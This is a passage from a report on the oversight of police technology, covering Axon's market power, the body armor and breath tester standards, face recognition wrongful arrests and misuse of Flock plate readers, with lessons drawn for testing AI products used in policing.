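Legal challenges to Axon's market position have had limited success. In 2018 Axon bought Vievu, a struggling body-camera competitor, from the equipment maker Safariland. The Federal Trade Commission challenged the purchase in 2020, and Axon responded by arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal courts could hear Axon's argument. The commission then dropped its case, as PYMNTS's *FTC Drops Case Against Axon After Supreme Court Victory* reported, before anyone had ruled on whether the purchase harmed competition.

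Baltimore, Augusta in Maine and Howell in New Jersey have filed their own suit against Axon. They allege that Axon bought Vievu to obtain four large contracts, including New York City's, and then sharply raised prices for customers with few alternatives, according to Techdirt's *Three Cities Sue Axon; Claim It Has A Monopoly On Body Cams* (2024). In January 2025 Judge Robert Kirsch dismissed the claims about stun guns. He also dismissed the cities' request for a court order against Axon because they had not shown that they planned to buy its cameras, MLex's *Axon, Safariland get US antitrust claims trimmed in case over tasers* (2025) reported. The claim that Axon unlawfully maintained a monopoly in body cameras survived, according to Law360's *Township of Howell, Monmouth County, New Jersey v. Axon Enterprise, Inc*, and in May 2025 the cities argued that they had fixed their request to make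 Axon sell Vievu. Baltimore's lawyers still listed the case as current in July 2026 on Cohen Milstein's page *In Re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation*.

### Private substitutes for public rules

Many police departments buy their policies as well as their equipment. Lexipol, a private company founded in 2003, sells ready-made policy manuals and updates them when the law changes. The law professors Ingrid Eagly and Joanna Schwartz found in *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking* (2018) that more than 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states used Lexipol, including as many as 95% of police agencies in California.

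They considered this a valuable service, particularly for small agencies. A department with eight officers is unlikely to have a lawyer who can follow court rulings and rewrite its policies, so without the service it may have an outdated manual or none. Shared policies could also reduce the differences between departments. But Eagly and Schwartz objected that Lexipol works for profit, concentrates on limiting legal liability and gives the public little chance to see or influence how it writes the rules. A department can limit its liability by writing safer rules, but also by writing rules so vague that officers seldom break them.

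When Axon released the TASER 10, it also published a guide to writing Taser policies and worked with Lexipol on an updated model policy. Involving the manufacturer makes practical sense because older policies may not fit the TASER 10, which lacks some functions of earlier models, such as causing pain by pressing the weapon directly against a person. But it also means that a company that profits from the weapon, and may be sued over it, helps decide what counts as proper use.

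In 2018 Axon created a different kind of substitute, an AI ethics board of outside experts to advise it on new products. The board had some early influence. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. Such advice can affect thousands of departments at once, because none of them can switch on a feature Axon has not built.

In 2022 the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced plans to develop such drones for use against school shooters. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had no power to veto the project, and the members' public protest probably had more effect than the board's advice.

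## Body armor and breath testers: what a product standard covers

Buyers of body armor and breath testers rely less on manufacturers' claims than Taser buyers do, because the federal government sets a test for each product and publishes a list of the models that pass. Both tests date from the early 1970s, and approved products of both kinds later proved unreliable in use. The vest test did not detect that one fibre weakened with age, and the government withdrew its approval about two years after the first reported failure. The breath testers could measure accurately, but police staff calibrated some of them badly, an error no federal product test could have caught.

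### How a vest gets onto the list

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, published its first standard for police armor in 1972. Manufacturers voluntarily submit samples of a model to one of five approved laboratories, which places them against clay and shoots them. A vest fails if a bullet goes through it or leaves too deep a dent in the clay, because a bullet can injure the wearer even if the vest stops it.

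The current version of the standard, 0101.07, came out in November 2023. In *Implementation of NIJ Standard 0101.07 to Test and Evaluate Ballistic Resistant Body*, Greene, Gardner and colleagues from the institute and RTI International, a research organisation, explain how it works. A companion document lists the bullets and speeds for each level of protection. At the lower handgun level, for example, laboratories fire a 9 mm bullet at 398 metres per second. They also fire at a range of speeds to estimate the probability that a bullet will penetrate at the rated speed. That probability must be below 5%.

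Manufacturers submitted more than 2,000 models under the previous version of the standard between 2009 and the end of 2024, and about 36% failed initial testing. The public list had just over 440 models in early 2025.

### The Zylon failure

In the summer of 2003, a bullet went through the front of a police officer's vest in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, and seriously injured him. Second Chance Body Armor had made the vest from layers of Zylon, a strong fiber from the Japanese company Toyobo. The National Institute of Justice's *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005) calls this the first case reported to the institute in which approved armor appeared to have failed against a bullet it was designed to stop. More than 260 approved models from 16 manufacturers contained Zylon, and police may have had over 240,000 such vests.

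The institute obtained used Zylon vests from departments across the country and fired six shots at each. In the main round of tests, at least one bullet penetrated 60 of the 103 vests. Of the other 43, all but four let a bullet dent the clay too deeply. These vests were not necessarily typical of all Zylon armor, and the institute cautioned that the results did not prove that every model had a problem. But the tests showed that officers could not tell a sound vest from a weak one by looking.

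Moisture and light seemed to be breaking a particular part of the Zylon molecule. In 22 vests from an earlier round of tests, the fibres had lost an average of 41% of their estimated original strength. The Forest Hills shooting was harder to explain, because when the institute artificially aged vests of the same type and shot them, no bullet went through.

The approval process had missed the weakness because laboratories tested only new vests. Toyobo, which supplied Zylon, had acknowledged in a technical bulletin, revised in 2001, that heat, humidity and light weakened the fiber. But vest makers did not have to show that their products would last.

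In August 2005 the institute withdrew approval from Zylon models unless the manufacturer could prove they would still work throughout their warranty. It told officers to keep wearing their Zylon vests until they had replacements, because a weakened vest was still better than none. The Justice Department set aside $33.6 million for new vests, according to American City & County's *DOJ Allots $33.6 Million To Replace Zylon Vests*.

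The government also sued Toyobo, alleging that the company had known since at least 2001 that Zylon degraded quickly in normal heat and humidity, and had published misleading data that understated the problem. After Second Chance recalled some vests in late 2003, Toyobo allegedly ran a publicity campaign to persuade other manufacturers to keep selling theirs. The Justice Department's *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims* states that this delayed the government's investigation by several years. Toyobo settled in 2018 without a finding of liability. Aaron Westrick, a former Second Chance employee who had filed one of the lawsuits, received almost $5.8 million of the settlement.

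The Justice Department (2022) announced the last settlement, with Honeywell, in October 2022, bringing the total to more than $136 million. This was 17 years after the institute withdrew its approval. The threat of a lawsuit may deter the next supplier, but litigation was far too slow to protect officers who were wearing Zylon in 2003.

### Testing after approval

The 2005 rules required every manufacturer to disclose the materials in its vests. Manufacturers also had to supply evidence that a model would last through its warranty, or have a company officer certify that such evidence existed. The institute accepted certificates because there was no agreed way to test how armor holds up over years of police work.

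Laboratories now imitate some of that wear by tumbling vests in a machine before shooting them. Under the previous version of the standard, they fired bullets at the tumbled vests at a reduced speed. Greene and colleagues report that the current version requires full speed, and that laboratories should aim for any creases from the tumbling.

Approved models also undergo follow-up inspection and testing, but less often if the factory has a certified quality-control system, which gives manufacturers a financial reason to adopt one. Follow-up ends when a manufacturer stops making a model, according to CJTTEC, the centre that helps run the programme. Officers may therefore be wearing vests whose models are no longer inspected or tested.

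The change to the new standard is slow. The National Institute of Justice published the first list of models that meet it on 23 June 2026, and follow-up testing of those models should begin in early 2027. Its *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor, NIJ Standard 0101.07* indicates that the previous list will remain available until at least the end of 2029.

### Grants with conditions

A voluntary standard has little effect unless buyers insist on it, and a federal grant programme gives vest buyers a reason to. The Bulletproof Vest Partnership pays up to half the price of a vest for state, local and tribal agencies, but only if the model meets the institute's standard. Between 1999 and 2018, it spent $447.7 million on more than 1,294,000 vests for over 13,100 jurisdictions, according to the Justice Department's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Will Yield $11 Million*. For this fairly modest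 subsidy of about $346 per vest, the government gained influence over purchases by thousands of small agencies that it does not control.

It later used the same money to influence how they used the vests. Since fiscal year 2011, agencies applying for a grant have needed a policy that requires officers to wear their armor. The Congressional Research Service's *Body Armor for Law Enforcement Officers* (2015) says the Justice Department wanted to reduce deaths and make sure officers wore the vests it had helped to buy. CJTTEC's *Tips for Chiefs and Executives* reports that, in surveys of officers, the share of agencies with such a policy rose from 59% in 2009 to 92% in a study released in 2012.

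The timing suggests that the condition worked but doesn't prove it. The department introduced it after a sharp rise in officer deaths and injuries in 2010, which might have persuaded many police chiefs to adopt the policy anyway. As with body cameras, a written rule also doesn't show whether officers follow it on patrol. Agencies could also buy armor through a second federal grant programme. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called in *Law Enforcement Body Armor* for more consistent requirements across the two programmes.

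The evidence on lives saved is a count kept by a survivors' club run by the International Association of Chiefs of Police and DuPont, which makes the competing fibre Kevlar. The club recorded more than 3,000 people in law enforcement who survived shootings or other incidents between 1987 and 2018 because they were wearing armor. Body armor clearly saves lives, but without a controlled comparison, the count can't show how many of those people owe their survival to the standard, since some would have worn a good vest without it.

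### An approved breath tester with no written procedure

A breath tester estimates how much alcohol is in a driver's blood. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard for these devices in 1973 and its first list of approved models a year later. The 1993 revision of the standard requires testing at five alcohol levels from zero to 0.16%, which is twice the usual legal limit. NHTSA's *Highway Safety Programs; Conforming Products List of Evidential Breath Alcohol Measurement Devices* (2017) lists two machines made by Draeger, the Alcotest 7110 MKIII-C and the Alcotest 9510.

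Approval shows that a model can measure accurately, but each machine also needs regular calibration. Staff heat a solution with a known alcohol content to the temperature of human breath, feed the vapour into the machine and check its reading. J. J. Keller's *NHTSA product lists* (2025) notes that federal rules for workplace alcohol tests require calibration checks. For the police machines in Massachusetts and New Jersey, calibration was up to each state.

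In Massachusetts, the Office of Alcohol Testing, a unit of four scientists in the State Police crime laboratory, had to certify every breath tester once a year. The state began using the Alcotest 9510 in June 2011. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan*, Gaziano (2023) wrote for the state's highest court that the office had no written procedure for calibrating and certifying machines until September 2014. Its scientists ticked boxes on worksheets and passed on their methods by "word of mouth around the lab".

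About 600 defendants jointly challenged the Alcotest 9510. In February 2017 a judge ruled that the machine could produce reliable results, but that the office's certification methods before September 2014 did not. Prosecutors could still use a result from that period if they showed that staff had properly calibrated the particular machine.

Before this ruling, the judge had ordered the office to hand over all of its certification worksheets. The office produced 1,976, of which 11 recorded a failure, and intentionally withheld another 432 that all recorded failures. The defendants therefore saw a failure rate of 0.6%, when the rate across all 2,408 worksheets was 18%. Each worksheet records one certification attempt, and one machine could fail more than once.

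The office's supervisor argued that failed attempts were irrelevant because police never used a machine until it had passed. But frequent failures give a defendant good reason to ask how carefully staff judged the passes, and the state later agreed that the withheld worksheets would have helped the defence. Prosecutors hadn't known about the worksheets either. An employee's testimony in one drunk-driving case and a public records request revealed them in August 2017.

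A state investigation found that the office had a history of withholding evidence. In January 2019 the judge excluded the office's results from most pending cases until it sought accreditation from an outside body, trained its staff in their duty to disclose evidence and put key documents online. The judge later found that the state had met these conditions by 18 April 2019. Poor calibration therefore led to the exclusion of results from 2011 to 2014, and the concealment extended the exclusion by more than four years.

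The defendant in *Hallinan* had admitted to drunk driving in 2013 after a breath test showed 0.23%, nearly three times the limit, and her lawyer told her the case was unwinnable. In April 2023 the court allowed her to withdraw that admission. It also ruled that the state had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants who were tested from 1 June 2011 to 18 April 2019. Those defendants no longer have to prove misconduct in their own cases, and prosecutors can't use the breath results at a new trial.

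This did not automatically overturn their convictions. Silvia, who had been one of the state's lead lawyers in the litigation, explains in *Breath Test Litigation Update* (2023) that defendants who pleaded guilty must show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known of the misconduct. One defendant failed to show this and lost her appeal in the Massachusetts Appeals Court (*Commonwealth v. Amber Ivy*, 2024).

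The court did not determine how many of the 27,000 results were wrong. The machine is still in service, and the Massachusetts State Police's *Breath Test Operator's Manual* (2026) requires trainees to complete a test on it.

New Jersey's regulation required breath testers to be calibrated twice a year but did not specify how. The state had a written procedure, but prosecutors alleged that a State Police coordinator had skipped one step and falsely certified that he had done it. The step was to check the solution's temperature with a thermometer traceable to national measurement standards. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy*, Timpone (2018) explains that this was the only temperature check that did not depend on equipment made and calibrated by Draeger.

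The state argued that the machine had enough other safeguards and that no other state using it required this thermometer. New Jersey's Supreme Court disagreed and ruled that results obtained without the thermometer check were inadmissible. The coordinator had calibrated machines that tested 20,667 people, and more than 13,000 of their cases had ended in findings of guilt (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2019).

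### Why the vest standard worked better

Investigators could shoot a used vest to see whether the bullet went through, but they could not repeat a driver's breath test months later, because the alcohol had left the driver's body. An inaccurate reading also looks the same as an accurate one. The Massachusetts courts therefore depended on calibration records held by the office under suspicion.

That office calibrated the machines, kept the records and decided which ones to disclose. Independent laboratories examined vests before sale, and the institute's follow-up programme did so afterwards. The grants added financial pressure on both manufacturers and police departments, while NHTSA's specifications covered only the breath-testing device.

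Police also had a strong interest in finding bad vests, since officers would be the ones hurt. A bad breath test put drivers at risk, many of whom pleaded guilty without seeing a calibration record. This difference in motive probably mattered as much as the design of the standards. Even so, the vest programme's own testing did not find the Zylon problem. The programme began investigating after a bullet had gone through an officer's vest.

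A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of the list of bullets. The institute can specify in advance what a vest must stop, and it can investigate when something on the list changes. When Remington altered the metal jacket of a 9 mm bullet used in the tests, the institute and its partners fired more than 1,100 shots into 104 panels to compare the two versions. The two performed similarly, and the testers could be fairly confident about what that meant for officers. An AI model may have thousands of uses, and good results in one use are weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

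A product standard is more practical for a finished product with a defined purpose. Assessors could test software that drafts police reports, for instance, by comparing its drafts with recordings of the incidents. Federal tests of face recognition are similarly narrow, and the EU AI Act ties its conformity checks for high-risk systems largely to their intended purpose. But a pass would apply only to the tested use, and it could become outdated when the developer changes the underlying model. Follow-up testing is therefore at least as important for AI as for vests, and testers can do it as long as they have access to each new version.

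No single buyer has as much influence over the customers of a general-purpose model as the vest programme has over police departments. Within policing, however, the federal government could require agencies that receive grants to buy tested AI products and follow rules for using them.

Some AI failures, such as computer code that won't run, are as obvious as a hole in a vest. Many others are as hard to spot as an inaccurate breath test result. For example, a false sentence in a police report can look as credible as a true one. Finding such errors requires the original recording, the AI's first draft and a record of the officer's changes. The Massachusetts case shows that someone other than the operator must also be able to obtain these records.

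## Face recognition: tested algorithms and uneven practice

Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces. As with body armor, a federal agency tests the technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly runs trials of algorithms from around the world, and the best make very few mistakes on good photographs. Police have still made more than a dozen known wrongful arrests after face recognition searches, according to *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, a list from the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. In the best-documented cases, most of the mistakes happened before or after the algorithm ran.

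### How a search works

A search starts with a probe photo, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every face in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is not the probability that the two photos show the same person.

The list of candidates the software returns depends on how the operator has set up the system. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, describes two arrangements. In one, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say the eight with the highest scores, however low those scores are. If the person in the probe photo isn't in the database, all eight are wrong. In the other, the software returns only candidates who score above a threshold, and it may return nobody.

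The operator can lower the threshold when a search finds no match. Grother illustrates this with the system sold by Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of photos from the internet. In his example, a search at a threshold of 45 finds nobody, and an optional second search at 42 produces two leads.

A reviewer then compares the candidates with the probe photo. If one appears to match, detectives should find separate evidence connecting that person to the crime before making an arrest.

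| Step | What the operator decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe photo | Whether the image is good enough to search | A blurred face can score highly against a stranger's |
| Database | Whether to search mugshots, licence photos or the internet | The culprit may not be in it |
| Candidate list or threshold | How many candidates to see, or how high they must score | Staff relax the setting until a name appears |
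| Human comparison | Who reviews the candidates, with what training and how much time | The reviewer picks a lookalike |
| Separate evidence | What counts as evidence, and who checks that it exists | Detectives skip this step or rely on the resemblance again |

The right threshold also depends on the size of the database. Suppose that an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If the culprit isn't in the database, the expected number of false matches is

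database size × false match rate.

That gives 0.25 for a database of 250,000 mugshots, 12 for one of 12 million and 1,000 for one of a billion. An operator who searches a larger database therefore needs a stricter threshold, which also misses more of the people who are in the database.

### What the NIST tests measure

Developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photos it keeps secret and publishes the results. By February 2023, NIST had evaluated more than 300 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Unlike the vest programme, NIST's testing doesn't certify products, so a police department can buy a poor algorithm or keep using an old one. Grother shows why an algorithm's age matters using two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them,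 while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

In the February 2023 results, an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a mugshot test with 12 million people. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in July 2024. The threshold for that result allowed a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the database. In August 2026, Idemia came first in the 12-million-person mugshot test, and its errors on visa and border photos were more than 40% lower than in 2025, according to Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*.

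Police often have worse photos than those used in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, which relied mostly on well-controlled portraits, with smaller sets of webcam, side-view and amateur pictures. Newer algorithms can handle some difficult images. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it from later photos in which he had turned his head up to 90 degrees. Those searches had a correct match to find because he was in the database, but the person in a police photo may not be. Grother also shows that a tiny image, 32 by 24 pixels, can produce a high score against the wrong person, so a bad photo can lead to a false match as well as a missed one.

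Error rates also differ between demographic groups. For one algorithm, at a threshold meant to give a false match in one search in 500, Grother reports a rate of about one in 16 for East Asian women and one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. An operator who sets one threshold for everyone may not know how much the false match rate varies by group.

The tests don't cover the human review of candidates, and reviewers are a weaker safeguard than they may seem. Grother says algorithms are far better than people at comparing photos of strangers. In a 2018 study he cites, trained examiners and people with exceptional face memory did about equally well on average, but individuals within each group varied widely. A reviewer can still rule someone out by noticing a small feature that appears in only one of the photos. But when two people look very much alike, a second look at their faces adds little,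 and detectives need other kinds of evidence.

### A lead treated as an identification

Vendors tell police to treat a match only as an investigative lead. Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, quotes one vendor's statement that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". Many departments' own policies include a similar rule.

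*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) examined whether police corroborated face recognition matches before arresting people. It identified 75 departments that used the technology, 40 of which shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 17 of these lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

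The two-thirds figure counts departments that made face recognition arrests without independent corroboration, so it doesn't measure the share of arrests that lacked it. The 23 departments are also not a random sample, because they all had detailed records and were willing to share them. Police may also arrest the right person on poor evidence. In Florence, Kentucky, officers arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration, and one of those people pleaded guilty. Still, the investigation shows that a written instruction often failed to change what detectives did.

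The arrest of Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis shows how several steps can fail in turn. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform. A detective searched a regional mugshot database with a blurry image of an attacker whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, and the city's policy warned against basing any decision solely on a result. The detective picked Gatlin from the results, although nothing else tied him to the crime.

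Officers then showed photos of six men to the guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered little. The guard first discarded Gatlin's photo and pointed to another man. He chose Gatlin only after an officer prompted him. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 2024. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

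Even a fair line-up would have been weak evidence. The software selects people because they resemble the culprit, so a witness who picks the same person may only be confirming the resemblance. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that police may in effect trick witnesses this way. A department that counts a line-up as corroboration can comply with the wording of its policy without having any independent evidence.

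Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami in 2024 even though face recognition software had identified him correctly. A better algorithm would not have helped, because a bank investigator had mistakenly sent police footage of Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque instead of footage of a fraud at the same branch that day. His lawyer said police never checked the time of the transaction or Vernau's bank accounts.

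### Angela Lipps

In spring 2025, a woman defrauded several banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a Clearview search on the photo from a fake ID, which led to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* that West Fargo police said they never had enough evidence to charge anyone. But they passed the result to Fargo police, whose detectives wrongly assumed the search had also used the surveillance photos.

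A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail and then almost two in Fargo. According to her legal complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), part of her time in Tennessee went to resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota before police took her there, and her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee during the frauds. She left jail on Christmas Eve.

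Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, acknowledged errors but defended the arrest. He argued that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case and found probable cause (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). Fargo police also say they took investigative steps that did not involve AI, though Sottile found it unclear what other evidence connected Lipps to the crimes. Her complaint alleges that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the surveillance footage. The city has denied her allegations and asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*). Prosecutors dismissed the charges but can refile them, and Fargo's interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that they might.

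Clearview's customer was West Fargo, but Fargo, which had no face recognition software of its own, decided whether to seek a warrant. Zibolski said his department's leaders hadn't known about West Fargo's system and would not have allowed its use. A vendor's instructions to its customer can easily get lost when the customer forwards a name to someone else.

Fargo issued its first policy on face recognition on 25 March 2026, eight months after the arrest. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) bans searches through other police agencies and requires officers to send requests to approved state and federal centres instead. Officers should submit every available image of the suspect, and a supervisor must check for independent evidence before a case goes to prosecutors. The document carries the copyright of Lexipol, which sells ready-made police manuals. The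 policy's examples of ways to confirm an identity include checking bank records, phone data and social media accounts, but the social media check could easily become another comparison of faces.

A vendor could build some safeguards into the software, for example by rejecting very poor images, setting a minimum match threshold and printing a warning on every result that officers share. It could also refuse some police customers, as Microsoft does by limiting police use of its AI services. But a vendor normally can't see whether a detective has checked an alibi. Even where the law requires police to follow the vendor's instructions, as the EU AI Act does, someone with access to the case file has to check whether they did.

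### Detroit after the Williams settlement

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a store. A trained Michigan state examiner had picked his photo from hundreds of possible matches. She later testified that she "loved" details such as the thickness of the man's lips and his pattern of facial hair. The state police said they rely on investigators to corroborate such leads, but Detroit's investigators relied partly on the examiner's choice.

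In a settlement announced in June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence about a suspect identified by the software before they seek an arrest warrant. This is stricter than an instruction to treat a match as a lead, because it specifies what police must have and when. A prosecutor or judge can ask for the evidence before approving a warrant. Because the promise is part of a legal settlement, Detroit also has more reason to keep it than a department has to follow a software manual.

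The results so far are encouraging but hard to interpret. Detroit police wrongly arrested another person, Porcha Woodruff, in February 2023, while Williams's lawsuit was under way. The ACLU's list, which runs to August 2025, includes no Detroit arrest after the settlement, though it includes later arrests in Phoenix, New York, Fargo and Orlando. But wrongful arrests can stay hidden for years, and one city's record over 14 months can't show that the rule worked. Detroit might have had no new case even without the rule, or its police might have searched less often.

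### Central institutions in the UK

England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces, so national bodies can reach all of them far more easily than an American agency could reach 18,000 forces. The Home Office, a national inspectorate and the College of Policing, which writes professional guidance, all help oversee how forces use technology. *Who governs the algorithm?* (Winch, 2026) describes a new national initiative, Police.AI, and a £140 million investment in police AI over three years. Some of the money is for more live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people.

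Shared testing could save each force from having to judge algorithms and thresholds alone, but it has not removed the technology's problems. Winch, a former police superintendent, writes that live face recognition has had biases that affect women and people with darker skin. He also notes that Britain has no comprehensive AI law, and he wants more forces to set up ethics panels like the one that advises West Midlands Police.

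The evidence does not show that central testing has made wrongful arrests rarer in Britain than in the United States. A comparison would need the number of searches and errors in both countries, and the American figures don't exist. The two countries also use the technology differently. A live camera alert gives an officer seconds to decide whether to stop someone, while a detective with a probe photo has days to look for evidence. Central testing can catch a biased algorithm or a badly chosen threshold, but it would not have led Fargo's detectives to check where Lipps had been.

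### The case for the tool and the missing count

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Investigators in that case also gathered phone location data and social media posts, and they secured more than 1,200 convictions. Without the software, detectives often depend on witnesses, who also make mistakes. The National Registry of Exonerations, which tracks overturned convictions, has recorded 986 cases since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness identification, more than a quarter of its total. In Fargo, a state centre later ran a search using the surveillance photos and gave police other potential suspects. A match can be a useful lead if detectives remain open to evidence that it is wrong.

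Nobody knows how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools, but most departments don't have to report their searches and few keep good records. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be alarming if police had run 10,000 searches, but very rare if they had run ten million. The known cases are also a minimum, because defendants can't challenge a search they never learn about. For *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that police seldom told the people they arrested that they had used the software. In early 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure.

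Fargo's new policy requires the police department's own investigations commander to review searches and the outcome of each case monthly, but it doesn't require the department to publish the review. If departments published such reviews, researchers could begin to calculate error rates and compare departments that use the same software.

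## License plate readers: optional safeguards that became mandatory

Police searches of license plate cameras leave a record that most face recognition searches lack. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that leads the American market, logs who made each search, when, and for what stated reason. But until August 2026, it let each police department decide whether to require a case number and whether to have software scan the log for signs of misuse.

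### How one search reaches thousands of agencies

Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles and record the plate, make, model and colour, along with the time and place. Without a warrant, officers can search the database by plate number or by description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers, or put a plate on a "hot list" and get an alert whenever a camera photographs it. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the company has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and records 20 billion plates a month. A camera costs a department around $3,000 a year. Flock says its system helps police with a million investigations a year, and police credited it with helping to find the suspect in a mass shooting at Brown University.

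Each department chooses whether to share its data, and most share widely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed millions of searches and found many that had little to do with serious crime. The police of Buford City Schools, a Georgia district with about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether families lived in the district. Some searches covered over 5,800 camera networks across the country. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches across 6,306 networks and gave "EMPLOYMENT" as the reason. Buford's officials defended their searches, and departments elsewhere have no say in which reasons Buford accepts.

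Drivers in one city therefore depend on how well every connected department supervises its staff. Suppose that a share p of departments have someone who will misuse the system, and that they are scattered at random. If a city shares its data with n departments, the chance that at least one of them has such a person is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.5%, the chance is about 5% with 10 partners, 39% with 100 and 95% with 600. Careful supervision of the city's own officers does not reduce this chance. Hutto, Texas, stopped using its cameras in September 2026 partly because its partner agencies did not have to follow the city's policies.

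San Francisco found a smaller version of this problem in a routine audit. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that analysts from another organisation used a regional intelligence centre's access to run 299 searches on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, which California law prohibits. Each search also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, any of which could have found it in their own logs. The 299 searches were 0.005% of the total over about a year, which implies roughly six million searches of one city's cameras. San Francisco's police chief cut off the centre's access.

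### Officers who searched for people they knew

Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, could not work out how her former boyfriend, the police chief of nearby Braselton, always knew where she had been. According to Flock's logs, he looked up her license plates and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. She learned the extent of his searches from a website that compiles search logs released under public records laws. A judge refused her a restraining order because she couldn't prove that the stalking was continuing. State investigators later arrested the chief on charges that included stalking, and he died before his trial.

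The Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, including 46 who used Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. One former California deputy received six years in prison for stalking and other crimes.

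These searches already broke the rules. Flock's contracts limit its system to "bona fide investigations", and most departments forbid officers to use any police database for personal reasons. As with face recognition, the written rules did little to prevent misuse where nobody checked whether officers followed them.

### From optional to mandatory

Flock had two tools that could have helped departments enforce their rules, and it made both optional.

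| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Flock lets departments require a case number for every search. |
| April 2026 | Flock launches Audit Assistance, software that scans searches for suspicious patterns. Departments can choose to turn it on. |
| Early August 2026 | The Post publishes its count. A Flock spokesman says about one in four agencies have turned on Audit Assistance. |
| 13 August 2026 | Flock announces that it will make both tools mandatory by the end of the year. It puts uptake of Audit Assistance at more than a third. |
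| 11 November 2026 | Flock's updated announcement still gives the end of the year as the deadline and contains no newer figure for uptake. |

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, had previously rejected calls for tighter limits on customers. "I don't think it's our job to police the police," he told Forbes in 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), he said he had waited because he hoped state and local lawmakers would quickly make the optional features compulsory, but they hadn't. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, welcomed the change but saw no reason Flock hadn't required case numbers from the start. He also thought it backward to depend on one company for a protection the law should require everywhere.

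Low uptake does not prove that departments were indifferent, because they had had less than four months to adopt the software, which launched on 16 April (Georgia CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). But they had been able to require case numbers for over a year, and *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) gives no uptake figure for that option, saying only that results were "promising". The agencies that volunteered were probably not the ones that most needed the tools.

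Departments have a reason not to check for misuse, because finding it is embarrassing and can lead them to lose the system. In St. Charles County, Missouri, Flock's representatives told the police chief about its audit tool. Two days later he learned that a civilian employee had made "an abnormal pattern of searches", according to KCUR's *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (2026). The department then gave up its Flock cameras. A department that never checked its logs would have avoided the scandal, at least for a while. This is a strong argument for making audit tools mandatory, and it also applies to the optional settings in software that drafts police reports.

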